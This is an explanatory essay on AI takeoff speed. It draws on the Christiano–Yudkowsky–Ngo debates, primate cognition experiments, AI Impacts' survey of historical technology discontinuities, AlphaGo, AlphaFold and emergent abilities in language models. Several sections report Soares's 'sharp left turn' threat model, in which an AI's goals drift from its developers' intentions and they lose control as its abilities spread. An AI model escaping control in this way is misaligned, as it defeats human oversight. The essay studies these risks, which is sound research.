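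Ngo's other claim is that AI developers will overlook things too. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limits. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. He also thinks AI is harder to steer than most technologies because an automatic process designs most of the system and developers do not understand the result in detail.

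One reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, 50% and 30%, to get only a 15% chance that Christiano's reply succeeds, assuming that it needs both claims to hold and that they are independent. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, explaining that with each further layer of argument he became less sure he was discussing the right thing. Other readers thought he had the first claim backwards, since an easy change to a chimpanzee's brain that makes a huge difference sounds more like a reason to expect jumps.

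In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection. Humans evolved, he said, so there were obviously simple changes that made apes much better at culture. He argued that the smoothness of progress depends on what is being selected for, not on the optimiser's skill. Even if AI developers were as clumsy as evolution, Shah would expect smooth progress as long as they judged their systems by usefulness. He gave the analogy of a physics student who has learned a lot of mathematics and then takes up abstract algebra. The student improves rapidly at algebra, but only because they had been trying to learn physics until then.

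Ngo replied that one can describe the same history as evolution optimising badly for fitness, since culture eventually turned out to be very good for fitness. Shah accepted this was possible but thought it a poor way to make predictions, and asked whether a single monkey with a little primitive culture would really have more offspring. They also disagreed about a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much steadier progress than in human evolution, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one in human evolution.

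Shah seems to have the better account of Christiano's argument, because even a clumsy process can detect small gains in whatever it measures. But AI developers may not measure the right thing. Ngo's most worrying suggestion is that they may train a system on tasks that are easy to mark and hope that the resulting skills carry over to harder ones. General ability would then be a side effect of training, as it was in evolution. Ngo calls the risk of getting abilities other than the intended ones "capabilities misspecification".

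Christiano responds that people still compare finished systems and keep the useful ones. AI development therefore has a kind of selection that evolution lacked, although it only happens when a system is ready to test. Users also help smooth the results. Ngo points out that an animal has to be reasonably good at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can make up for an AI's weaknesses and use it for the parts of a job it does well.

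### Apes, children and culture

All these arguments assume that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in some general ability. To test this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes, including how tools work. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, communicating, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do.

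| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at understanding the physical world, although their brains were already much larger. They did about twice as well on the social tasks, and their largest advantage was in learning from a demonstration. These results count against the idea that a bigger brain makes an animal better at everything. They fit the view that humans are specialised for learning from each other and get most of their later advantages that way.

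The comparison is not entirely fair to the apes. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected soon afterwards that the testers were all human, so only the children were tested by members of their own species. The children could also understand some speech. Human brains develop slowly, so equal scores at age two and a half do not rule out a large difference in adult reasoning that has nothing to do with culture.

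Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, later tested whether groups could build on their members' discoveries. They used a puzzle box with three stages that had to be solved in order and gave increasingly better rewards. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, even though each group had the box for 30 hours. In five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it, though they had much less time. The children taught and copied each other and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

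Adult humans without the right culture can also be helpless. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) describes how the European explorers Burke and Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on a local fern called nardoo, as the Aboriginal people there did, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Both men died, although Aboriginal people with the same kind of brain had lived there for many generations using inherited knowledge.

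Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading for AI. Humans have symbolic language and cumulative culture, which chimpanzees essentially lack, so he calls the gap a zero-to-one difference that nobody can repeat. This may slightly overstate the contrast, since chimpanzees, killer whales and elephants all pass some habits from one generation to the next. Even if language can only arrive once, there might be some other ability that both humans and present AI systems lack.

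Culture also doesn't rule out a threshold, as a simple model shows. Suppose a population keeps 90% of its knowledge from each generation to the next and makes new discoveries equal to 6% of what it knows. It loses more than it gains, so its knowledge shrinks towards whatever individuals can work out alone. If copying improves so that it keeps 95%, its knowledge grows by 1% a generation and can keep growing indefinitely. A small improvement in copying therefore turns decline into growth, although knowledge takes about 70 generations, or some 1,700 years, to double.

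The model has a sharp change in direction but no sudden jump in knowledge. This fits an argument Christiano made to Yudkowsky in 2021, that cultural evolution should overtake biological evolution when the two are about equally fast, rather than suddenly appear at an enormous speed. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in our history that happened. Nobody has a good answer, but farming came so long after modern brains that cultural evolution probably began slowly.

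### Has AI already made the same transition?

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it under control stop working. Part of the case for it was that natural selection produced brains, which then gained abilities far faster than natural selection could produce them. On this view, training could similarly produce a faster learning process inside an AI.

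In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development does not share. Natural selection changes the genome once a generation, while a brain learns throughout life. A person who learned one tiny thing every second for thirty years would have learned nearly a billion things, and almost none of it would reach the genome. For most of history, nearly all learning disappeared when the learner died. Humans began to preserve more of it, though imperfectly, by telling their children what they knew. Pope attributes the jump to this retention of knowledge rather than to a sudden large improvement in brains' ability to learn.

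AI developers do not face this loss. Training stores what a system learns directly in the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, and developers can copy these settings to as many machines as they like. Developers also train new language models on a large part of humanity's written culture. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* therefore concludes that AI has already gone through the transition that made humans so powerful.

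Supporters of Soares's argument say that evolution illustrates something general about how optimisation works, which should also apply to AI. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope replied that the human jump would be strong evidence for such general factors if it was almost certain to happen with them and almost impossible without them. But if the loss of each generation's learning would have led to the jump anyway, the jump is almost no evidence for the general factors. Christiano had put the same limit on the chimpanzee comparison, but Pope gave a more specific cause.

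Pope's argument looks somewhat weaker for systems that reason at length before they answer. Such a system can work something out during a task and lose it when the task ends, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. If AIs became much better at passing these discoveries on, their abilities might improve quickly. But developers can train a system on its own written reasoning, while evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes. That makes the loss easier to repair, and developers have obvious reasons to do so gradually.

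Pope thinks rapid progress is still possible, because AI could help with AI research or seek out its own learning material. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* quotes him as expecting neither to cause as large a relative jump as culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a process many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. Early versions of both already exist, so researchers can experiment with them. His argument is therefore stronger against a repeat of human evolution than against a fast takeoff in general.

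### How much can one case support?

Only one species has developed a technological civilisation, and other differences in animal intelligence have had much smaller effects. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards. Chimpanzees are probably smarter than leopards but do not rule over them, and leopards sometimes eat them. Greater intelligence alone does not reliably bring dominance, though it might above some level that only humans have reached.

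The starting point, the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, is also uncertain. Chimpanzees are not that ancestor, since they have been evolving for as long as humans have since the two lines separated. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, a review of field research at Gombe in Tanzania, says that attempts to reconstruct the ancestor remain speculative because African ape fossils from the period are so scarce. Some researchers think neither chimpanzees nor bonobos resemble it very closely. If it was already better than chimpanzees at learning from others, humans changed less than the usual comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

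The human case is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that had developed science could ask how it came to do so. Even if the change required extraordinary luck, everyone who studied it would belong to a species that had been lucky. The human case therefore shows that such a change can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect it.

How fast the change seems also depends on the timescale used to measure it. Yudkowsky calls the last 10,000 years an eyeblink in evolutionary time, and suggests that the equivalent gap between mediocre and excellent self-improvement in AI might be a month. If the six million years since the split corresponded to seventy years of AI research, 10,000 years would indeed be about six weeks. But 10,000 years is also about 400 human generations, during which people worked steadily on farming, writing and machinery. Evolution gives no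 reason to prefer one timescale to the other.

Brain size alone may explain some of the difference. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman compares a human's larger brain and longer childhood to a bigger AI model with more training. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and a child that takes many years to grow up may die before it reproduces. Evolution would favour these traits only where they brought enough extra offspring to outweigh these drawbacks. AI companies can raise money for bigger models and more training as soon as they expect a return, without waiting for the right ecological conditions.

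The human case is good evidence that very general intelligence is possible without a completely new kind of brain, and that its precursors can have little impact despite being similar in design. It is much weaker evidence that AI will skip the useful stages in between, because evolution was not selecting for usefulness and culture explains much of what happened. It should still make anyone who expects smooth progress somewhat less confident, particularly if general ability turns out to be a by-product of the tasks developers train on. After weighing the arguments, Ngo shifted slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems about right.

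## Did earlier technologies advance smoothly when people paid to improve them?

The history of technology should be a better test of the optimisation argument than evolution, which is a single case that nobody directed. It includes many cases where people chose what to improve and paid for it. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators, and counted how often they jumped.

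### How the survey found its jumps

The researchers began with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They thought of some themselves, found others online and in 2015 offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they looked for a metric with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They counted a point as a jump if it was at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large jump if it was at least a century ahead.

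They found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large. The earlier data were often too sparse or uneven to show clearly that the trend had broken. Only 14 discontinuities were both large and clear, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
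| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
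| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and clear jump. The share would probably be lower in a random set of trends, because the researchers looked for trends where they suspected jumps. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. Some trends covered only short periods, though, so the researchers may also have missed some jumps.

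In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found more jumps than she expected. She says much of the data is unreliable, but she would be surprised if better data added more than three events to the list of ten or removed more than three. An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it was a jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug, though terrible to take, already worked. Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but two obscure earlier gins may have been larger advances.

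### Which kinds of metric jumped

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by type. Technical metrics measure physical quantities such as the intensity of light, while product metrics describe things people use, such as ships and buildings. Within each group, performance is roughly the main point, and a feature is something else that is good to have. For example, cotton ginned per person per day is product performance, and the size of a ship is a product feature. A few metrics are meant to measure overall value, including cost.

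| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

None of the three measures of value in the last row had a discontinuity. This is roughly what the optimisation argument predicts, since people mostly pay for a product to do its job well. But product features, which are also commercial, had more than four times as many jumps per trend as technical features. Jumps seem to depend on whether the metric covers one aspect of a thing or its overall performance.

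However, these samples of trends are small. Six trends picked at random from the 38 would have about a 4% chance of including no large discontinuity, and three would have about a 10% chance of including no discontinuity of any size. Even these percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because several trends overlap, including four for the height of buildings and other structures. Grace adds that value is particularly hard to measure, so jumps in it are easier to miss.

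The result also depends on how the metrics are sorted. Since none of the six product performance trends had a large jump, AI Impacts must have put the speed of Atlantic messages in another category, even though speed is the main reason to send a telegram. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by a ship that took over a week, and there was no gradual improvement between the steamship and the cable. Investors also didn't behave as the optimisation argument suggests. The first cable failed after about a month, and its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864.

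The telegraph seems to be the best counterexample in the survey, though speed doesn't measure how much a cable could carry. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so it could carry fewer than 150 words a day. A ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The total amount people could say to each other across the Atlantic hardly changed in 1858.

None of this tests the optimisation argument directly. Grace would still like someone to find out whether trends jump less when people put more effort into maximising them. Until somebody does, individual cases are more informative than the totals.

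### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump took eleven more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace of about one every 500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. It finds no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence is weak. The Manhattan Project, which developed the first bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

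AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* treats this as some evidence that progress is smooth on the metrics people care about most. Armies care about explosive power per unit of weight, but they care more about destruction per dollar.

Nuclear weapons are less like the example of the expensive gun, whose makers could see the threshold coming and crossed it as soon as they could afford to. A few years before the first nuclear weapons were built, even physicists generally thought they were impossible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it realised this was feasible, rather than saving up for one first, so nuclear weapons were probably already worth building when people discovered them.

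If so, the smooth trend in cost-effectiveness was partly luck. Had physicists discovered fission thirty years later, after industry had found cheaper ways to enrich uranium, the first bomb might have been cheap enough for cost-effectiveness to jump along with explosive power. AI could see the same kind of jump if researchers discover a method long after it would have been worth using.

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said a development like the atomic bomb was at the limit of what he found plausible for AI. Yudkowsky later remarked that someone could surely draw a graph on which even the bomb looks like business as usual. This is a fair warning against choosing a metric afterwards, but it applies less to cost-effectiveness, which the optimisation argument specifies in advance. Christiano answered that the bomb would have become significantly better value than ordinary weapons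 after a few more years and a few tens of billions more dollars.

### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber in 1919. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liner record. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The Wright brothers' first aircraft, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 mph, about as fast as the record liner crossing of 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have kept up that speed across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing needed a range of around 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, without suddenly becoming four times faster, but the extra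 speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross.

A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew had flown across the ocean in stages, but they took more than ten days, longer than a liner would have taken. This fits well with Yudkowsky's claim that a precursor can have most of the technology and little of the impact. Ordinary travellers, however, benefited much later. Alcock and Brown were competing for a newspaper's cash prize, and airlines did not begin regular aeroplane services across the Atlantic until 1939. The number of people who flew across would show a more gradual change than the speed record does.

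The first intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to gain enough speed early on to reach its target. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which no aeroplane could reach at the time, so the first missile to go that far had to break the speed record by a huge margin. It cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

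Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and physics could be used to calculate how fast they would be able to cross an ocean. Someone watching rockets would have had years of warning that the record for Atlantic crossings alone did not provide. For AI, this is a reason to track methods that are still worse than the leading ones but are improving faster.

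### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough of them, so its owners moved it to the Atlantic. Its cargo holds were never full, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it in 1864. It then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

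Earlier builders could presumably have made a much larger ship, but they had no good reason to. The record jumped because somebody was willing to lose a lot of money on size. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, may be a similar case. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record AI Impacts knows of was around one mile. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

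Neither case is much evidence against the optimisation argument, because few customers were paying for enormous ships or very high artillery shells. But both show that raw capability can jump when one rich buyer wants something the market doesn't. A government might similarly train an AI model several times larger than any company could justify to its investors. This was easier when leading models were cheap, since few organisations can now spend five times as much as the largest AI companies.

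### Chess and image recognition

Progress in chess programs is unusually well documented because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated them for decades. It uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point in 2008 is noticeable even though it was only four years ahead.

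The list covers programs that people could run on ordinary computers. It leaves out Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero. It therefore shows smooth progress in the products on sale but doesn't rule out jumps in what laboratories had built.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition and persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, that drop would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts tried other ways of expressing the error rate and still found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

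This is weaker evidence of smoothness than it seems. Two earlier points are barely enough to establish a trend. Even a perfect program could not have passed the test on the plain error rate. Cutting the error from 25.8% to zero in one year would have equalled less than eleven years of progress at the earlier rate, so it would have come less than ten years early. AlexNet also mattered more to the field than its place on the chart suggests, because it showed researchers which method to work on next.

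### Did Go jump because spending jumped?

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump in AI was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. He thought this was a bad surprise for anyone who had expected smooth progress. Christiano replied that Go programs had been improving steadily since 1980, by about one stone a year. (A stone is the usual unit of handicap in Go, and DeepMind treated it as worth about 230 Elo points.) He estimated that the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier. About one of those stones came from running it on more hardware, so this version was close to the trend.

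Later versions were much stronger. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best system of 2017, which learned entirely by playing against itself, was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of around 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, so the system came eleven years early. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences. His final guess was still about ten years, twice his initial figure and barely enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

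Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen to measure Go skill in stones after the event, because that made AlphaGo look predictable. He also thought the rise from strong amateur to top professional was an enormous leap for four years. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That addresses the suspicion about hindsight, but Christiano's own calculation still produced a ten-year gap.

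Christiano explained the gap by the jump in spending, from mostly one programmer's work to DeepMind's large team. Chess gives this explanation some support, because its goal is as clear as Go's, far more people had worked on chess programs, and those programs improved smoothly. But Go differed from chess in other ways, and DeepMind used a new method as well as spending more. Christiano gave no spending figures and said he did not know the history in much detail. A proper test would plot Elo against total spending on Go programs to see whether AlphaGo still stood out.

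Even if the explanation is correct, people can use it only if they know which spending to count. Yudkowsky said that companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but that no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build anything like it. In 2014 an observer could have counted the heavy investment in software or the almost nonexistent investment in Go. AlphaGo therefore does not refute the claim that progress is smooth where people already invest heavily, but it shows how easily one can mistake investment in a broad field for investment in a specific problem within it.

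### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a harder case for Christiano because many laboratories had worked on the problem for decades. Researchers test their methods every two years in a competition that scores predictions from 0 to 100. On the most difficult proteins, the best methods typically scored around 40 or less between 2006 and 2016. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

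AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points was plainly a jump compared with the decade before DeepMind entered, but it was only about a year ahead of the trend set by the gain of almost 20 points in the previous two years. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 shocked the field even after the first version had done so. He attributed this to DeepMind's ability to combine many known ideas in one system, which he thought no other laboratory could match.

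Usefulness may have changed more sharply than accuracy. According to Yudkowsky, AlphaFold 2, unlike the first version, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Christiano said in 2021 that he did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost, but a high score alone does not show that AlphaFold 2 did so. Of the four AI cases, AlphaFold 2 still seems the best evidence for Yudkowsky, because a small number of people overtook an established field on the quality that field was trying to improve.

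### What the base rate says about AGI

The simplest way to apply the survey to AI is to use its rate of jumps. On average, each trend had one large and clear discontinuity per thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points produced such a jump. The yearly rate and the rate per data point may give similar answers for slow technologies, but they don't for AI. Suppose an AI metric sets a new record every month for ten years. We would expect 0.01 large jumps in that time using the yearly rate, but about 1.7 using the rate per data point.

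Neither prediction is reliable. A metric that doubles every year could almost never jump by a century of progress at its usual rate, so finding very few such jumps would not show that its progress was smooth. Measuring AI jumps in months of recent progress would be more useful, but the survey gives no base rate for jumps measured that way.

In 15 of the survey's 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, when YBa₂Cu₃O₇ broke the temperature record for superconductors, the average gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect fast progress over the next few years rather than a return to the old trend.

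Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about which technologies AI resembles. Christiano expects it to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing. He argues that an innovation usually starts out too weak to matter much, and that by the time it is important, many people in an industry are improving it. The Wright brothers' aircraft fits this description. Yudkowsky thinks people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them, and that one could just as well compare AGI with the first aeroplane or the first atomic bomb. He also expects AGI to be more dangerous than any of these technologies because it will be unlike them.

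If Yudkowsky is right about that last point, no survey of older inventions can settle the matter, and he can't use jumps in those inventions' progress as strong evidence for his own view either. AI Impacts' record gives modest reason to expect overall performance to improve more smoothly than individual features do. It gives much less reason to expect this when a new method comes from an area with little earlier investment, or when one quality has to reach a threshold before another matters.

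## Can general abilities appear suddenly in a trained model?

An aeroplane's speed was no use on the Atlantic route until it had enough range to make the crossing. Some researchers think AI has a similar but far more important threshold in general reasoning. Below it, a system would be good only at the kinds of task it was trained on. A little above it, the system could take up chemistry, engineering and persuasion at about the same time, without special training in any of them. Steady improvements by developers could then still produce a sudden jump in abilities.

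### A core of general reasoning

Yudkowsky's version starts from the wide range of subjects that human brains can learn. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he explained this range by arguing that the brain is large but the idea that makes it work is much smaller, and that a simple pattern can apply very widely. For instance, a child who learns the rule for addition, rather than memorising a table of sums, can add numbers they have never seen.

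In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection might produce human intelligence. Someone who built the equivalent in software could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got its breadth differently, by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns.

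AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm whose discovery would cause a jump. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental skills needed for Go might be nearly all that many other activities require. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare, so AI Impacts finds the argument weak without some reason to think intelligence is unusually simple. And if existing methods already contain the algorithm, discovering it can no longer cause a jump.

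The best-known form of the idea is the "sharp left turn", which Soares (2022) describes in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so many routes through training should lead to a system that can master fields as different as physics and psychology. He thinks nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards what its developers want, so he expects them to lose control just as its abilities spread.

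Soares says he is not talking about AI that redesigns itself. He points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky likewise told Ngo that he had always seen self-improvement as a way for a capable AI to go much further, rather than as the way AI would reach human-level generality.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares concedes that people have already seen most of the evidence he expects before the turn, so today's sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out the opposite case, that good behaviour extends further than ability does. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will work and how closely people will supervise them. Researchers can still study one part of the idea now.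 If a core of general reasoning exists and training can find it abruptly, they might see smaller sudden changes of this kind in the models they already train.

### Would generality come early and weak?

Christiano expects designers to accept high costs to get generality early. If they do, AI systems will cross the universality threshold long before they become roughly human. As an invented example, the first general system might do a clerk's work for $1,000 an hour. Few people would buy it, and its effect on the world would grow as the price fell. Christiano thinks people instead picture a weak AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks over time. In that case, the system would cross the threshold only when it became roughly human, and everything would change at once.

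This reply fails if generality depends on one missing idea, because no amount of money could produce generality without it. Christiano considers that unlikely. In 2018 he thought people could already have built universal AIs, which would keep learning on their own to any level of ability, given enough time. He thought nobody had done so because these systems would have been extremely slow and universality did not yet improve performance. He did not explain his reasoning and said his case did not rest on this claim. If he was right, crossing the threshold to universality need not have any noticeable effect, and when a general system starts to matter depends on its speed and cost.

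Yudkowsky objected that early generality does not by itself make a takeoff slow. Christiano's view also requires AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not so general that extra compute would make it overwhelmingly powerful. That AI has to arrive about four years before the more dangerous kind, and Yudkowsky saw no argument for such a gap.

Language models have so far developed in the order Christiano expected. They could write passable text on almost any subject years before they could do demanding work in most fields. Yudkowsky can answer that this breadth is still shallow. It therefore helps to look at how particular abilities appear as models grow, and what happens inside a model when they do.

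### The abilities that seemed to switch on

In 2022 many researchers thought they had seen abilities appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a chart, the score stays near chance as training compute increases, then rises well above chance.

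They collected dozens of examples. In the selection below, compute is measured in arithmetic operations, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Ability | Model and parameters | Compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the working | LaMDA, 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
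| Solving word problems better by reasoning in steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The word-meaning test shows how a threshold could mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM had a broadly similar design and scored above chance when Google made it large enough.

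These results are much weaker evidence for a core of general reasoning than they first appear. The last ability in the table needed about 28,000 times as much compute as the first. If one core produced them all, they should have appeared at more similar amounts of compute. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Instruction-following, for example, first seemed to need a model of 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it from smaller models by training them differently.

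The charts also have large gaps between models. PaLM's result changed somewhere between its versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the larger version used about eight times as much compute. A developer that quadruples its compute each year would take eighteen months to make that increase. The ability could have grown gradually between the two versions, and two points on a chart could not show it.

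### How a metric can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer counts only when every token is right, gradual improvement in the accuracy of each token can produce a sharp rise in the score.

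Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the whole answer is right with probability *p* to the power *L*.

| Chance that each token is right | 5-token answer fully right | 20-token answer fully right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
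| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the 20-token answer rises from about 1% to 36%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from four to one. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model at 0.80 has almost a one in three chance of getting none right, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all.

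Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to model size through the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They assumed that loss per token equals (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as models get larger. The chance of a correct token is then *e* to the power of minus the loss. Raising that chance from 0.80 to 0.95 means cutting the loss from 0.22 to 0.05. If α were −0.5, this would take 19 times as many parameters.

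"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 family models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models got larger, the share of fully correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model put the highest probability on the right option and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model puts on the right answer. The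 researchers also deliberately created apparent jumps in simple image-processing networks by marking them more strictly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because it does not account for why the quality of intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance.

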